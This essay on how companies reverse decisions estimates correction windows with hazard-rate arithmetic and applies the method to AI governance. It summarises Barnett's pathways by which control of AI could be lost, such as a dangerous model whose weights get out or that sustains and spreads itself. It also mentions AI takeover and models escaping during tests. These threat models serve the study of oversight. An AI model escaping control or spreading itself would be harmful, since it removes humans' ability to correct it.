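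The FTC sued Facebook, now called Meta, in December 2020, more than eight years after the Instagram sale closed. It accused the company of illegally protecting a monopoly by buying Instagram and the messaging service WhatsApp. The case survived Meta's second attempt to have it dismissed and went to a six-week trial in spring 2025, according to JD Supra's *Federal Court Doesn't "Like" FTC Claim That Meta Is a Monopolist*. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025.

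The delay weakened the case. The law the FTC used let it stop only conduct that "currently violates the law or imminently will," according to the ruling quoted in Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025). The FTC therefore had to prove that Meta was a monopoly in 2025 rather than in 2012, but the judge found that Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

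Boasberg never had to decide how Meta would separate Instagram, so his ruling is not evidence that separation was technically impossible. The case also differs from the others because the purchase was a great success for Meta, which never wanted to reverse it.

### Do outsiders slow a reversal down?

Reversing a decision should take a company longer after many outsiders have acted on it, and some of the cases fit this pattern. Almost nobody had built anything around Unity's fee, and Unity began to back down within days. Thousands of apps used Facebook's data about users' friends, and Facebook gave them a year's notice before cutting off access. An industry depended on IBM's old design, and IBM failed to replace it.

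The software license changes do not fit this pattern. Valkey, the fork of Redis, had 52 regular contributors in its first year, while OpenTofu, the fork of HashiCorp's Terraform, had 31. Yet Redis returned to open source in 13 months, and HashiCorp has not returned. Google's exit from China does not fit the pattern either. Google left within ten weeks of announcing its change of policy, although tens of millions of people there used its search engine.

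When outsiders leave, they give a company a reason to reverse its decision. Redis, for example, had depended on outsiders for most of the changes to its code. But outsiders also build alternatives that continue after the company reverses the decision. Their actions are therefore a better guide to what the company will fail to recover than to how soon it will formally reverse the decision.

The speed of a formal reversal seems to depend more on who has to agree. Elastic, Redis, Unity and Google could each act alone, while IBM needed its competitors to adopt a new design and the FTC needed a judge to agree. But even a company that can act alone may be slow to decide. When Redis's creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, rejoined the company in late 2024, he found that staff had already been discussing a return to open source for a long time (Willison, 2025, *Redis is open source again*).

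### How often companies undo acquisitions

Acquisitions are one of the few kinds of corporate decision whose reversals researchers have counted systematically. Kaplan and Weisbach (1992), in *The Success of Acquisitions*, followed large acquisitions completed between 1971 and 1982. By the end of 1989, the buyers had sold or otherwise disposed of almost 44% of them. If the average acquisition had been in place for about 13 years, that is a hazard rate of roughly 4.5% a year.

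A later study found almost the same share. Of 1,365 mergers and acquisitions by large US companies between 1983 and 2010, 46% were eventually undone, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *M&A Breakups*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Mergers Fail and How to Spot Trouble Early* adds that undoing them took ten years on average. By this standard, Meta's continued ownership of Instagram after 13 years is not unusual.

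A company may sell a business that has done well, so these figures do not show how often companies corrected a mistake. Kaplan and Weisbach judged only 34% to 50% of the sales they could classify to be unsuccessful. If the sales they could not classify were similar, buyers undid a failed purchase in about 15% to 22% of all acquisitions. The study of 1,365 deals attributes up to 77% of breakups to failure, or up to 35% of all deals. Researchers evidently disagree more about what counts as a failure than about how often companies sell.

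The counts also miss bad purchases that nobody undid. Some managers keep a business because they have already spent so much on it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. This tendency is hard to measure because companies usually pay more for businesses that are worth keeping. Guenzel (2020) avoided the problem by studying purchases in which the buyer paid with its own shares. If the stock market rose between the agreement and the closing, the purchase became more expensive for reasons unrelated to the business.

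Buyers whose costs had risen by chance in this way were less likely to sell later. An increase from the lower to the upper quartile of these cost changes reduced the rate of sales by 8–9%, and the effect was concentrated in years when the chief executive who had made the purchase was still in charge. Unity likewise canceled its fee under a new chief executive. But Trollope led Redis both when it left open source and when it returned, so a company does not always need a new leader to reverse a decision.

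### Why six cases do not give a base rate

None of the companies in the six histories got back everything it had before, but six cases are too few to show that full recovery almost never happens. Even if someone had picked the six at random from all attempted reversals, the true rate of full recovery could be as high as 39%, by the usual 95% standard.

The known cases are also far from a random sample. Journalists and historians write about disasters, while a company that quietly drops a bad policy after a week may leave no public record. Suppose companies attempt 1,000 reversals and 800 succeed. If 2% of the successes and 20% of the failures become well known, people will hear about 16 successes and 40 failures. Judging from those cases, they will think that 29% of attempted reversals succeed, when the true figure is 80%.

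The choice of cases can strongly affect how likely a fork seems after a license change. All three examples in the table, Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis, led to forks, so a fork would seem almost certain to someone who studied only those. But Foster's 2024 paper counts about 18 projects that companies had moved away from open source since 2018, and finds lasting forks of only five, little more than a quarter. All five resulted from decisions by those three companies. MongoDB, a database company that changed its license in 2018, had no lasting fork.

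The cases are not fully independent either. Redis's managers had seen what happened to MongoDB and Elastic before they changed their license, and Valkey's founders had seen two earlier forks. Companies and their critics learn from previous cases, which may be one reason the forks appeared faster each time.

AI companies differ from these examples in ways that could make reversal either easier or harder. They often move faster. OpenAI's board took back its chief executive in five days, and Meta went from closing its new models to publishing some of them again within months, while IBM launched the PS/2 more than five years after its first PC. AI companies also have much larger fixed payments, so fewer of them could give up a market as Google did. The losses in most of these histories were commercial. Only the Facebook case involved copies of something that could keep harming people after the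 company changed its policy, and that harm was small compared with what a dangerous AI model might do.

A forecaster can still use the six histories to look for easily missed obstacles, such as a notice period that gives people time to make copies or a legal test that becomes harder to meet each year. Probabilities have to come from complete counts. For a license change, a forecaster could start from five lasting forks in about 18 projects and raise the estimate if outsiders write much of the code, and for an acquisition, from about 4.5% a year.

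No comparable count exists for AI companies that withdraw models or weaken their safety promises. To make one, a researcher could list every such decision that a fixed group of companies announced in a given year, before checking which ones they later reversed. The list would include the dull cases missing from the table above.

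## Forecasting when a correction window closes

Counts of past reversals give a rough idea of how often companies undo decisions. But a board that doubts a decision also needs to know how much time it has left to reverse it, which it can estimate in eight steps.

1. Write a question that somebody can later settle, in the form "Can actor A restore X by date D for less than C?"
2. List the dated closing events in filings, contracts, settlements and limitation periods.
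3. List the gradual processes, such as customers' growing dependence on a product.
4. Estimate a hazard rate for each.
5. Estimate the lead time of the correction.
6. Count back to the latest safe start, the last day on which the company could begin and still have an acceptable chance of finishing in time.
7. Set dates for revising the forecast.
8. Score the forecast once the outcome is known.

### Writing the question and finding the dates

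Suppose an AI company has agreed in outline to sell its models only through one cloud company, and some of its directors now regret this. They could ask, "Can the board restore our right to sell through any cloud company by June 30 for less than $5 million?", because "Is it too late to change course?" has no clear answer.

A forecast that a company can still reverse a decision is hard to check, because if the board never tries, nobody will find out whether it would have succeeded. The directors should therefore name someone in advance, such as an outside lawyer, to judge from the contracts and accounts whether the company could still have reversed the decision. They can also make a separate forecast for each event that would close the window, since it's easy to check, for example, whether two companies have signed a contract.

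Many of the dates are in documents, such as the resale dates in Anthropic's share filing or the 21-day notice in OpenAI's agreement with California. Others depend on the law and on what a person knew at the time, like the three-year deadline that Musk missed in his case against OpenAI.

A correction window that closes gradually has no single end date, so the forecaster has to work out when the cost of reversal will pass the limit in the question. If moving customers back would cost $2 million today and the cost rises by 10% a month, it will pass a $5 million limit in about nine and a half months.

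### From hazard rates to a latest safe start

In the cloud example, the window could close if the partner signs the final contract, buys a stake that comes with a veto, or persuades a bank to make the deal a condition of a loan. The directors estimate the monthly hazard rates of these events at 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 respectively. A rate of 0.05 means roughly a 5% chance a month.

If the events are independent, the rates add up to h = 0.10. The chance that the window is still open after t months, called the survival probability, is

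S(t) = exp(−ht),

where exp(−ht) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −ht. In plain words, the chance shrinks by the same proportion every month, in this case by about 9.5%. It falls to one half after 0.693/h months, so the median closing time is 6.9 months.

The company cannot afford to drop the partner until it has found other sellers, which takes four months. If it begins now, the chance of finishing in time is exp(−0.10 × 4), or 67%. If the directors want at least a probability p of success and the lead time is L, the latest safe start is

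−ln(p)/h − L

months from now, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 60% chance, this gives 5.1 − 4 = 1.1 months. For a 70% chance it gives −0.4 months, so the directors have already missed the latest safe start.

The directors should fix the starting date at the outset and keep to it unless they learn something new. Otherwise they could misread the 1.1 months and keep postponing. If they wait two months and none of the three events happens, their chance of success from then on is still 67%, because the hazard rate is constant. They might conclude that waiting had not reduced their chances, and wait again. But at the outset, a plan to start after two months had only a 55% chance of success, because the window might have closed while they waited.

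The rates can come from past cases or from people who know the negotiations. If the company's lawyers estimate a 26% chance that the partner will sign within six months, the monthly rate is −ln(1 − 0.26)/6, or about 0.05. Past cases are harder to use when an event has never happened. If a group of companies has gone 20 company-years without the event, the true rate could still be as high as 15% a year at 95% confidence.

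### Events that happen together

The calculation above assumes that each event can happen without the others. But the partner might buy its stake only on the day it signs the contract, and the bank might make its loan on the same day. The three events would then fully overlap, and the directors should count only the largest rate.

| | Independent events | Fully overlapping events |
|---|---|---|
| Combined monthly hazard | 0.10 | 0.05 |
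| Median closing time | 6.9 months | 13.9 months |
| Chance of success if the company begins now | 67% | 82% |
| Latest start for a 60% chance | 1.1 months | 6.2 months |

The estimates for each event are the same in both columns, but the company has five more months to start in one of them. Most real cases fall between the two. If a forecaster lists ten ways a window could close and adds up their rates without asking which would happen together, almost any decision will look urgent.

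Events can also depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose the directors think the partner is equally likely to be eager, with a combined hazard of 0.18, or reluctant, with a hazard of 0.02. The average hazard is still 0.10, but the chance of finishing in four months is 70%, not 67%. If the window is still open after four months, the partner is probably reluctant, and the directors should lower their estimate of the hazard from 0.10 to about 0.075.

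### When the hazard rate is not constant

Scheduled events rarely have a constant hazard. Anthropic's share sale is an example. On October 19, 2026, traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave a 75% chance that Anthropic would officially announce the sale by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi Traders Put Anthropic's 2026 IPO Announcement Odds at 75%* (2026). A constant hazard would have implied a 22% chance of an announcement by November 1, but a separate contract with that deadline traded near zero for much of October, as EconoTimes' *Kalshi Puts Anthropic IPO Announcement Odds Near Zero Before Nov. 1* (2026) reported.

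The traders had good reason to treat the two periods differently. On October 19 Anthropic had not yet published its filing, so the 15-day rule alone ruled out a sale by November 1. The hazard of a sale was zero for the rest of October and very high in mid-November.

If the hazard changes over time, the forecaster adds up each month's hazard over the time the correction takes and uses the total in place of ht. Suppose the hazard is zero for two months and 0.5 in the third. A correction that takes two months is certain to succeed if it begins today, but has only a 61% chance if it begins a month later. Someone who spread the same total hazard evenly over the three months would put the chance at 72% if the correction began today, and would underestimate the benefit of starting at once.

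The hazard rises gradually as customers come to depend more on the product. If it starts at 0.02 a month and rises by 0.02 each month, a four-month correction that begins now has a 79% chance of finishing before the window closes. If the company waits four months and the window is still open, the chance falls to 57%. An open window is therefore less reassuring when customers are building more around the product every month.

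### Estimating the lead time

Plans are usually a poor guide to lead time, and records of similar work are better. The Pentagon, for example, planned to remove Claude in six months but took about seven. A company that has changed suppliers before can look up how long that took, and should include the weeks before anyone decided to act.

Uncertainty about lead time lowers the chance of success most when the closing date is fixed. If the window closes in exactly five months, a correction that always takes four months will succeed. One that is equally likely to take two months or six has the same average but fails half the time. With the constant hazard of 0.10, the same uncertainty slightly raises the chance of success, from 67% to 68%.

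The date people watch may also be later than the date that matters. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that, for someone trying to reduce the risk of AI taking control, the important date is when they lose the ability to reduce it significantly, which could be years before any takeover. On a smaller scale, outsiders may not notice that a company has lost its safety testers until a badly tested model fails, long after the testers have taken other jobs.

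### Points of no return that nobody can see

These calculations all assume that someone would recognize a closing event. Barnett (2026) doubts this in *The Closing Window*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where researchers have proposed an international agreement to restrict AI training. He asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, which they may later decide they need to do. This matters for company decisions because sometimes only a government could force a company to reverse one.

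Barnett imagines an agreement under which governments ban training runs above a certain size and monitor the large data centers that could carry them out. He describes 15 ways such an agreement could become difficult or impossible and rates how reversible each would be.

| What governments would lose | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of AI chips | Operators evade the monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | |
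| Effective limits on training | | Developers train across many small sites, or research restrictions fail | Algorithms become more efficient, or new methods make the limits obsolete |
| Control of dangerous models | | | Someone trains one, its weights get out, or a model that can sustain itself spreads |
| Political support | AI companies gain influence, states refuse inspections, or nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI, or power shifts between countries | |

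Training a catastrophically dangerous model and releasing its weights are two of the pathways that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse, and a single company can decide to do either. He puts the first point of no return at training, because nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Normal training leaves copies on many chips, and the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A regulator that plans to act at release could therefore be too late, even if the company keeps the model private.

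The pathways also overlap. One of the 15 is the training of a dangerous model, and according to Barnett's table of how the pathways affect one another, eight of the other 14 could lead directly to it. Adding up all 15 hazard rates would therefore count much of the danger several times. A forecaster could instead treat the training of such a model as one event that closes the window, and raise its hazard rate when chips are smuggled or inspections fail.

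Barnett gives no closing dates or probabilities, because he thinks nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. He gives estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model now needed 100 times as much computing as a developer could hide, the gap would close in 4.2 years at the slowest rate and 1.1 years at the fastest.

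He therefore recommends that governments act early by tracking AI chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor chips, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and starting talks between the United States and China. None of these steps would stop AI development by itself.

If no sign could show how close the point of no return is, this advice would be the same every year. A government could not use it to decide what to do first, and no outcome would prove it wrong. Officials who hear for ten years that the window is about to close may also ignore the warning when it is correct.

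This objection is much stronger against expensive measures than against cheap ones. Suppose keeping an option open is worth $100 million. A measure that costs $1 million is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing the option by more than one percentage point, and hardly anyone would need a precise forecast to believe it does. A measure that costs $40 million has to reduce the chance by more than 40 points, so its supporters owe the public a date and a probability. Barnett mostly recommends preparations he considers cheap, so his argument for them doesn't need dates, but it would not be enough to justify halting AI development now.

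People can also measure some of the pathways, even if nobody knows the exact threshold. Barnett reports that most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centers and that a few factories make almost all of the best chips. A forecaster could ask whether the share of computing power outside known data centers will exceed 5% by the end of 2028. If it stayed at 1%, officials would have a reason to worry less about that pathway.

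The estimated chance of success also depends on whether directors can see the closing event. In the cloud example, directors who see after two months that the event has not happened can return their estimate to 67%. If they could not tell whether the window had closed, their estimate would be 55% and would keep falling. This supports Barnett's advice to start early and gives companies a reason to make closing events easier to see, for example by recording every copy of a model's weights.

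### Calendar time and AI progress

Some correction windows close on a fixed date regardless of AI progress, such as when a lock-up on shares expires. Others close when AI reaches a certain level of ability, so the forecaster has to estimate when that will happen.

The usual measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours.

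Suppose a company has let AI agents approve changes to its training software without human review. Restoring the review would take four months, because the company would have to hire and train reviewers. Suppose also that people can follow the agents' work until the agents take on tasks of 216 hours, eight times the current horizon. The horizon would reach that length after three doublings, or 10.8 months, so the company must start restoring the review within 6.8 months.

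This date depends on how accurate METR's figures are. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would shift the date by about a month. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift the date by 4.3 months. The company would therefore learn more by testing how well its own staff can follow the agents' work than by refining the trend.

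The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects progress to speed up. Its forecasts rely heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

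Lifland and colleagues now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. Their methods give arrival dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

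At least two of these methods rely on evidence about Anthropic, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Outsiders also can't check much of that evidence. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could plausibly limit progress afterward.

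Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organizations will change more slowly and that this will set the pace of AI's effects on society. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay by two of them, compared AI with electricity and the internet. The three see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

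METR's November tests partly support them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so a company should not assume the gap will last.

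Each view changes the review example in a different way.

| Assumption | Window closes in | Lead time | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trend continues | 10.8 months | 4 months | 6.8 months |
| Time horizons grow twice as fast from now on | 5.4 months | 4 months | 1.4 months |
| The company gives agents harder work only a year after they can do it | 22.8 months | 4 months | 18.8 months |
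| The company is that slow and also takes a year to restore human review | 22.8 months | 12 months | 10.8 months |

The last row matters most for judging whether slow institutions are a reason to relax, as people often think. Slow adoption keeps a window open for longer, but the people who must correct a mistake work in the same slow organizations, so they need more lead time. In this example, the longer lead time uses up two-thirds of the time gained from slow adoption.

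A company does not have to decide which view is right. If its directors give the second row a 40% chance, a correction that starts in five months has a 60% chance of finishing in time, because it would do so in every other row. A correction that starts within six weeks would finish in time in all four rows.

Kapoor and colleagues' argument is most useful for decisions that involve customer dependence or contracts, where the correction window closes only as fast as people change how they work or sign documents. Forecasts of AI progress matter more when a company wants to keep control of its own AI research or judge how long a published model will remain harmless.

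### The record of past forecasts

Prediction markets forecast fairly well which AI company would go public first. *Anthropic Will Have IPO Before OpenAI Kalshi Says* (McIntyre, 2026) reported in September that traders strongly favored Anthropic over OpenAI. In October, Anthropic was the only one of 23 companies that Kalshi's traders thought more likely than not to announce a share sale in 2026. It began trading on November 19, ahead of OpenAI.

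A common way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. If the November sale met the contract's terms, the 75% forecast scored (1 − 0.75)² = 0.06, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. One success is weak evidence of Kalshi's accuracy, though, because it takes many forecasts to check whether events forecast at 75% happen three times in four.

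The market on Anthropic's value shows how much the wording of a question can matter. In early November, traders on a rival site gave a 65.5% chance to a value between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion, according to Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) put the value at the lower edge of that range. The shares closed their first day 17% above the offering price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). On a $1.5 trillion company, that gain is about $250 billion, the width of the range, so the winning bet could depend on whether the rules used the offering price or the closing price.

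That market was also small, with about $319,000 traded. Buying one contract on every range would have cost about $1.12 and paid $1, so the quoted prices were only rough probabilities. Boards can use such prices as one estimate of the hazard of a share sale, but not to judge whether the company could still reverse a decision after the sale.

Forecasts of AI progress have a mixed record. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027," a detailed scenario of rapid progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%. By November they and their colleagues estimated that AI's effect on the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model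 had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved earlier all year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines in August, and the group shortened them sharply in November. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should revise now. But three revisions would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four, so this is weak evidence that the group was too cautious.

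A revision can be premature too. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Less than two months later, after a model reached about 12 hours, she called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The plausible range for that model's time horizon was 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's figure in November was up to 27 hours, close to the original forecast, but the comparison is not exact because METR had switched to new, harder tasks. Anyone who forecasts a measurement should say what happens to the forecast if the measurement method changes.

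### Revising and scoring a forecast

Fixed dates for revision stop people from looking at a forecast only when they already want to change it. The AI Futures Project plans to revise its forecasts every quarter, but it published the November update five days after METR's report without waiting for the quarter to end. A board can also name events that would trigger an early revision, such as a new contract or the departure of the person who would lead the correction.

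It should also check the conditions attached to a forecast. Lifland and colleagues assumed there would be no substantial deliberate slowdown, and 20 days later Anthropic announced its training delay of at least six weeks. That delay is probably too short to count as substantial, but if several companies paused for longer, the forecast dates would no longer apply, though this wouldn't prove them wrong.

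Forecasters often mistake an announcement for the point at which a correction window closes. OpenAI could still drop its plan to end nonprofit control after announcing it, and Anthropic could still cancel its share sale after filing publicly. People who believe a window has closed may stop trying to reverse the decision, which can make their forecast come true.

They also miss extensions, such as OpenAI's two postponements of gpt-oss or an agreement to pause a limitation period. Before treating a deadline as fixed, a forecaster should find out who could move it and what they would gain. If there is a 30% chance of a two-month extension, a correction that will finish a month after the original deadline still has a 30% chance of being in time.

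Some forecasts avoid all of these errors only because they can't be wrong. "The window may be closing" is consistent with anything that happens afterward. The directors in the cloud example gave themselves a 67% chance of finishing in time. If they start at once and succeed, their Brier score is 0.11, and if the window closes first, it is 0.45. They couldn't learn much from either result alone, but about 13 of 20 such forecasts should come true.

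## Deciding how hard a decision should be to reverse

When companies make a decision, they can often make it easier or harder to reverse. Google and Anthropic both left themselves free to withdraw well-known safety promises, and both later did.

### Two promises that companies withdrew

In June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on drone video for the Pentagon, Google listed uses of AI that it would not pursue. Data Center Dynamics quotes the list, which included weapons, other technologies meant mainly to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list on February 4, 2025. It now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with international law and human rights (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). International law permits many weapons, so Google could now build some that the old list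 ruled out.

The pledge was company policy, so Google could drop it without outside consent. Fortune (2025) reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, defended the change by writing that democracies should lead in AI development. That may be a reason to supply weapons to democratic governments, but it isn't a reason to drop a promise to avoid surveillance that violates international norms. Senator Markey criticized the new language as vague in a letter to Google, which his office published.

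In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to stop making its models more capable, or to hold back new ones, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for a model's level of ability. A footnote ruled out the excuse that rivals' models were dangerous too. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and described the promise to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

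The exceptions then grew, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research institute GovAI. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From October 2024 it could also do so if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protections. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

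Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) turns several of the old requirements into recommendations for the whole industry and warns that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all competitors with such models have strong protections that Anthropic can't yet match.

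The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust therefore cannot veto changes, although it helps choose the board. By July 8 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, according to its changelog.

Anthropic mainly argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It also doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone, and cited a RAND report that describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible."

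Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold could have forced a very costly pause, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that openly abandoning an unworkable promise is better than silently breaking it, but argues that people had relied on this one. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute instead criticizes the policy for having always concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected the harm current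 AI can do.

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, and say it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges." They include safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Anthropic did weaken its pledge, but it announced and explained the February change in public, so "quietly" is a poor description.

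### What one company's promise can achieve

A promise that only one company keeps may still work, depending on its purpose. If Anthropic alone paused, that might do little to limit the total danger from AI, but it could prevent Anthropic's own models from escaping during tests, whatever its rivals did. Google's pledge also let employees know what they would not have to work on, and it could do that even if every other company sold weapons.

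A pause might also change what others do. Williams and Freund think it would have credibly signaled danger and could have prompted governments to act. Karnofsky expects the evidence of danger to remain ambiguous for a long time, so a company pausing alone would seem to be raising a false alarm. Nobody has tested this with a long pause. Anthropic's training delay in November 2026, nine months after it dropped the promise, shows that a company can hold back without having promised to. But Mowshowitz had said he would admit he was wrong about Anthropic only if it paused for an extended period at significant cost, and this delay hardly meets that standard because it was short and pleased investors.

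Nate Soares, who signed the statement, accepts that the right choice is unclear for a company that believes others will build dangerous AI anyway. He argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that such a company has an even greater duty to change those circumstances. Anthropic has taken some steps in that direction. In June 2026 it called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development," according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

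A company could go further by promising to pause as soon as certain named rivals sign the same promise and accept inspections. The promise would barely constrain the company if nobody else signed, and it would leave every rival with one less excuse for refusing. The companies would need a reliable way to check on each other, and legal advice on whether competition law lets them agree to slow down.

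### Are restraints easier to drop than expansions?

The record is mixed on whether companies can drop restraints more easily than they can undo expansions. Google and Anthropic each dropped a restraint in a day, and IBM never regained control of the PC, but some other cases don't fit this pattern.

Companies keep some of the limits they set for themselves. Two days after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic refused to give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and lost the Pentagon as a customer. In June 2020 Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use of its face recognition software, and in 2021 it extended the ban indefinitely.

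Companies also undo expansions. In November 2021 Facebook shut down the system that recognized people in users' photos and said it would delete face data on more than a billion people. Some reversals last only weeks. The US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release on June 9, 2026, because its safeguards could be bypassed. Anthropic redeployed the model on June 30, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

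These cases cannot show whether companies reverse restraints more often than expansions, partly because journalists rarely report that a company has kept a promise for another year. But there are good reasons to expect restraints to be reversed somewhat more often. An expansion gives customers, employees and suppliers a reason to oppose reversing it, while a restraint mostly protects members of the public, who may never have heard of it and usually have no contract that would let them sue.

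A company also gives up little by making a promise about the future until the promise has to be kept, which is when the company has the most to gain by breaking it. Mowshowitz puts more hope in a company taking a stand now than in its promise to take one later. Anthropic's two decisions in February 2026 fit this view. It kept the limits that the Pentagon was asking it to drop that week, and it gave up a promise about models it had not yet built.

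A company can reverse a decision and still be unable to undo some of its effects. Suppose a company that keeps its models' weights private has a 10% chance each year of starting to publish them, and one that publishes has a 10% chance each year of stopping. The two policies are equally easy to reverse, but after seven years there is a 52% chance that the first company has published weights it can never recall.

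### Ways to keep a correction possible

A company can prepare for a reversal when it makes the original decision. Most of the methods are familiar from other industries.

| Device | How it works | Cost | How it fails | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | A few users get the product first | Slower sales | The harm appears only at full scale | OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes |
| Expiry date | The decision lapses unless someone renews it | Repeated negotiation | Renewal becomes routine | Amazon's one-year ban on police use |
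| Termination right | One side can leave a contract after giving notice | A higher price, or the same right for the other side | The company has nowhere else to go | Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI |
| Second supplier | Another company can already provide the same thing | Testing and maintaining two versions | The second supplier falls behind | AMD made Intel's processors for IBM's PC |
| Rehearsed withdrawal | Staff regularly switch part of a system off | Brief disruption | The rehearsal is easier than the real event | Netflix shuts down its own servers at random |
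| Power to reopen a deal | A regulator can revoke its approval | Buyers take on more risk | The regulator is reluctant to use the power | European Union merger law |

A termination right is of little use without a second supplier that is ready to take over and can supply current versions of the product. IBM wanted two sources for the PC's processor, so Intel licensed AMD to make it. When Intel introduced a much better processor in 1985, it refused to share the design, and customers who wanted the new chip could buy it only from Intel. A company that negotiates for a second supplier should make sure the agreement covers later versions too.

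When a decision has an expiry date, it lapses if nobody acts, so the people who want to keep it have to make the case for renewing it. Companies that worry about drifting into danger should therefore put expiry dates on permissions, such as a six-month limit on permission to use an AI agent, rather than on safety rules.

Regulators may hesitate to undo a deal even when the law lets them. The European Commission can revoke its approval of a merger if a company gave it incorrect information. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it during its 2014 review of the WhatsApp acquisition, but it left the approval in place because its decision had not relied on that information alone. The power to revoke an approval may be more useful for deterring companies from lying than for undoing mergers.

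### Why a company might bind itself

Sometimes a company gains by making a decision harder to reverse. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so its enemy has to take its threat to fight seriously. Promises can work the same way. Schelling pointed out that companies benefit from being able to be sued, because this lets them make promises that lenders and business partners will believe.

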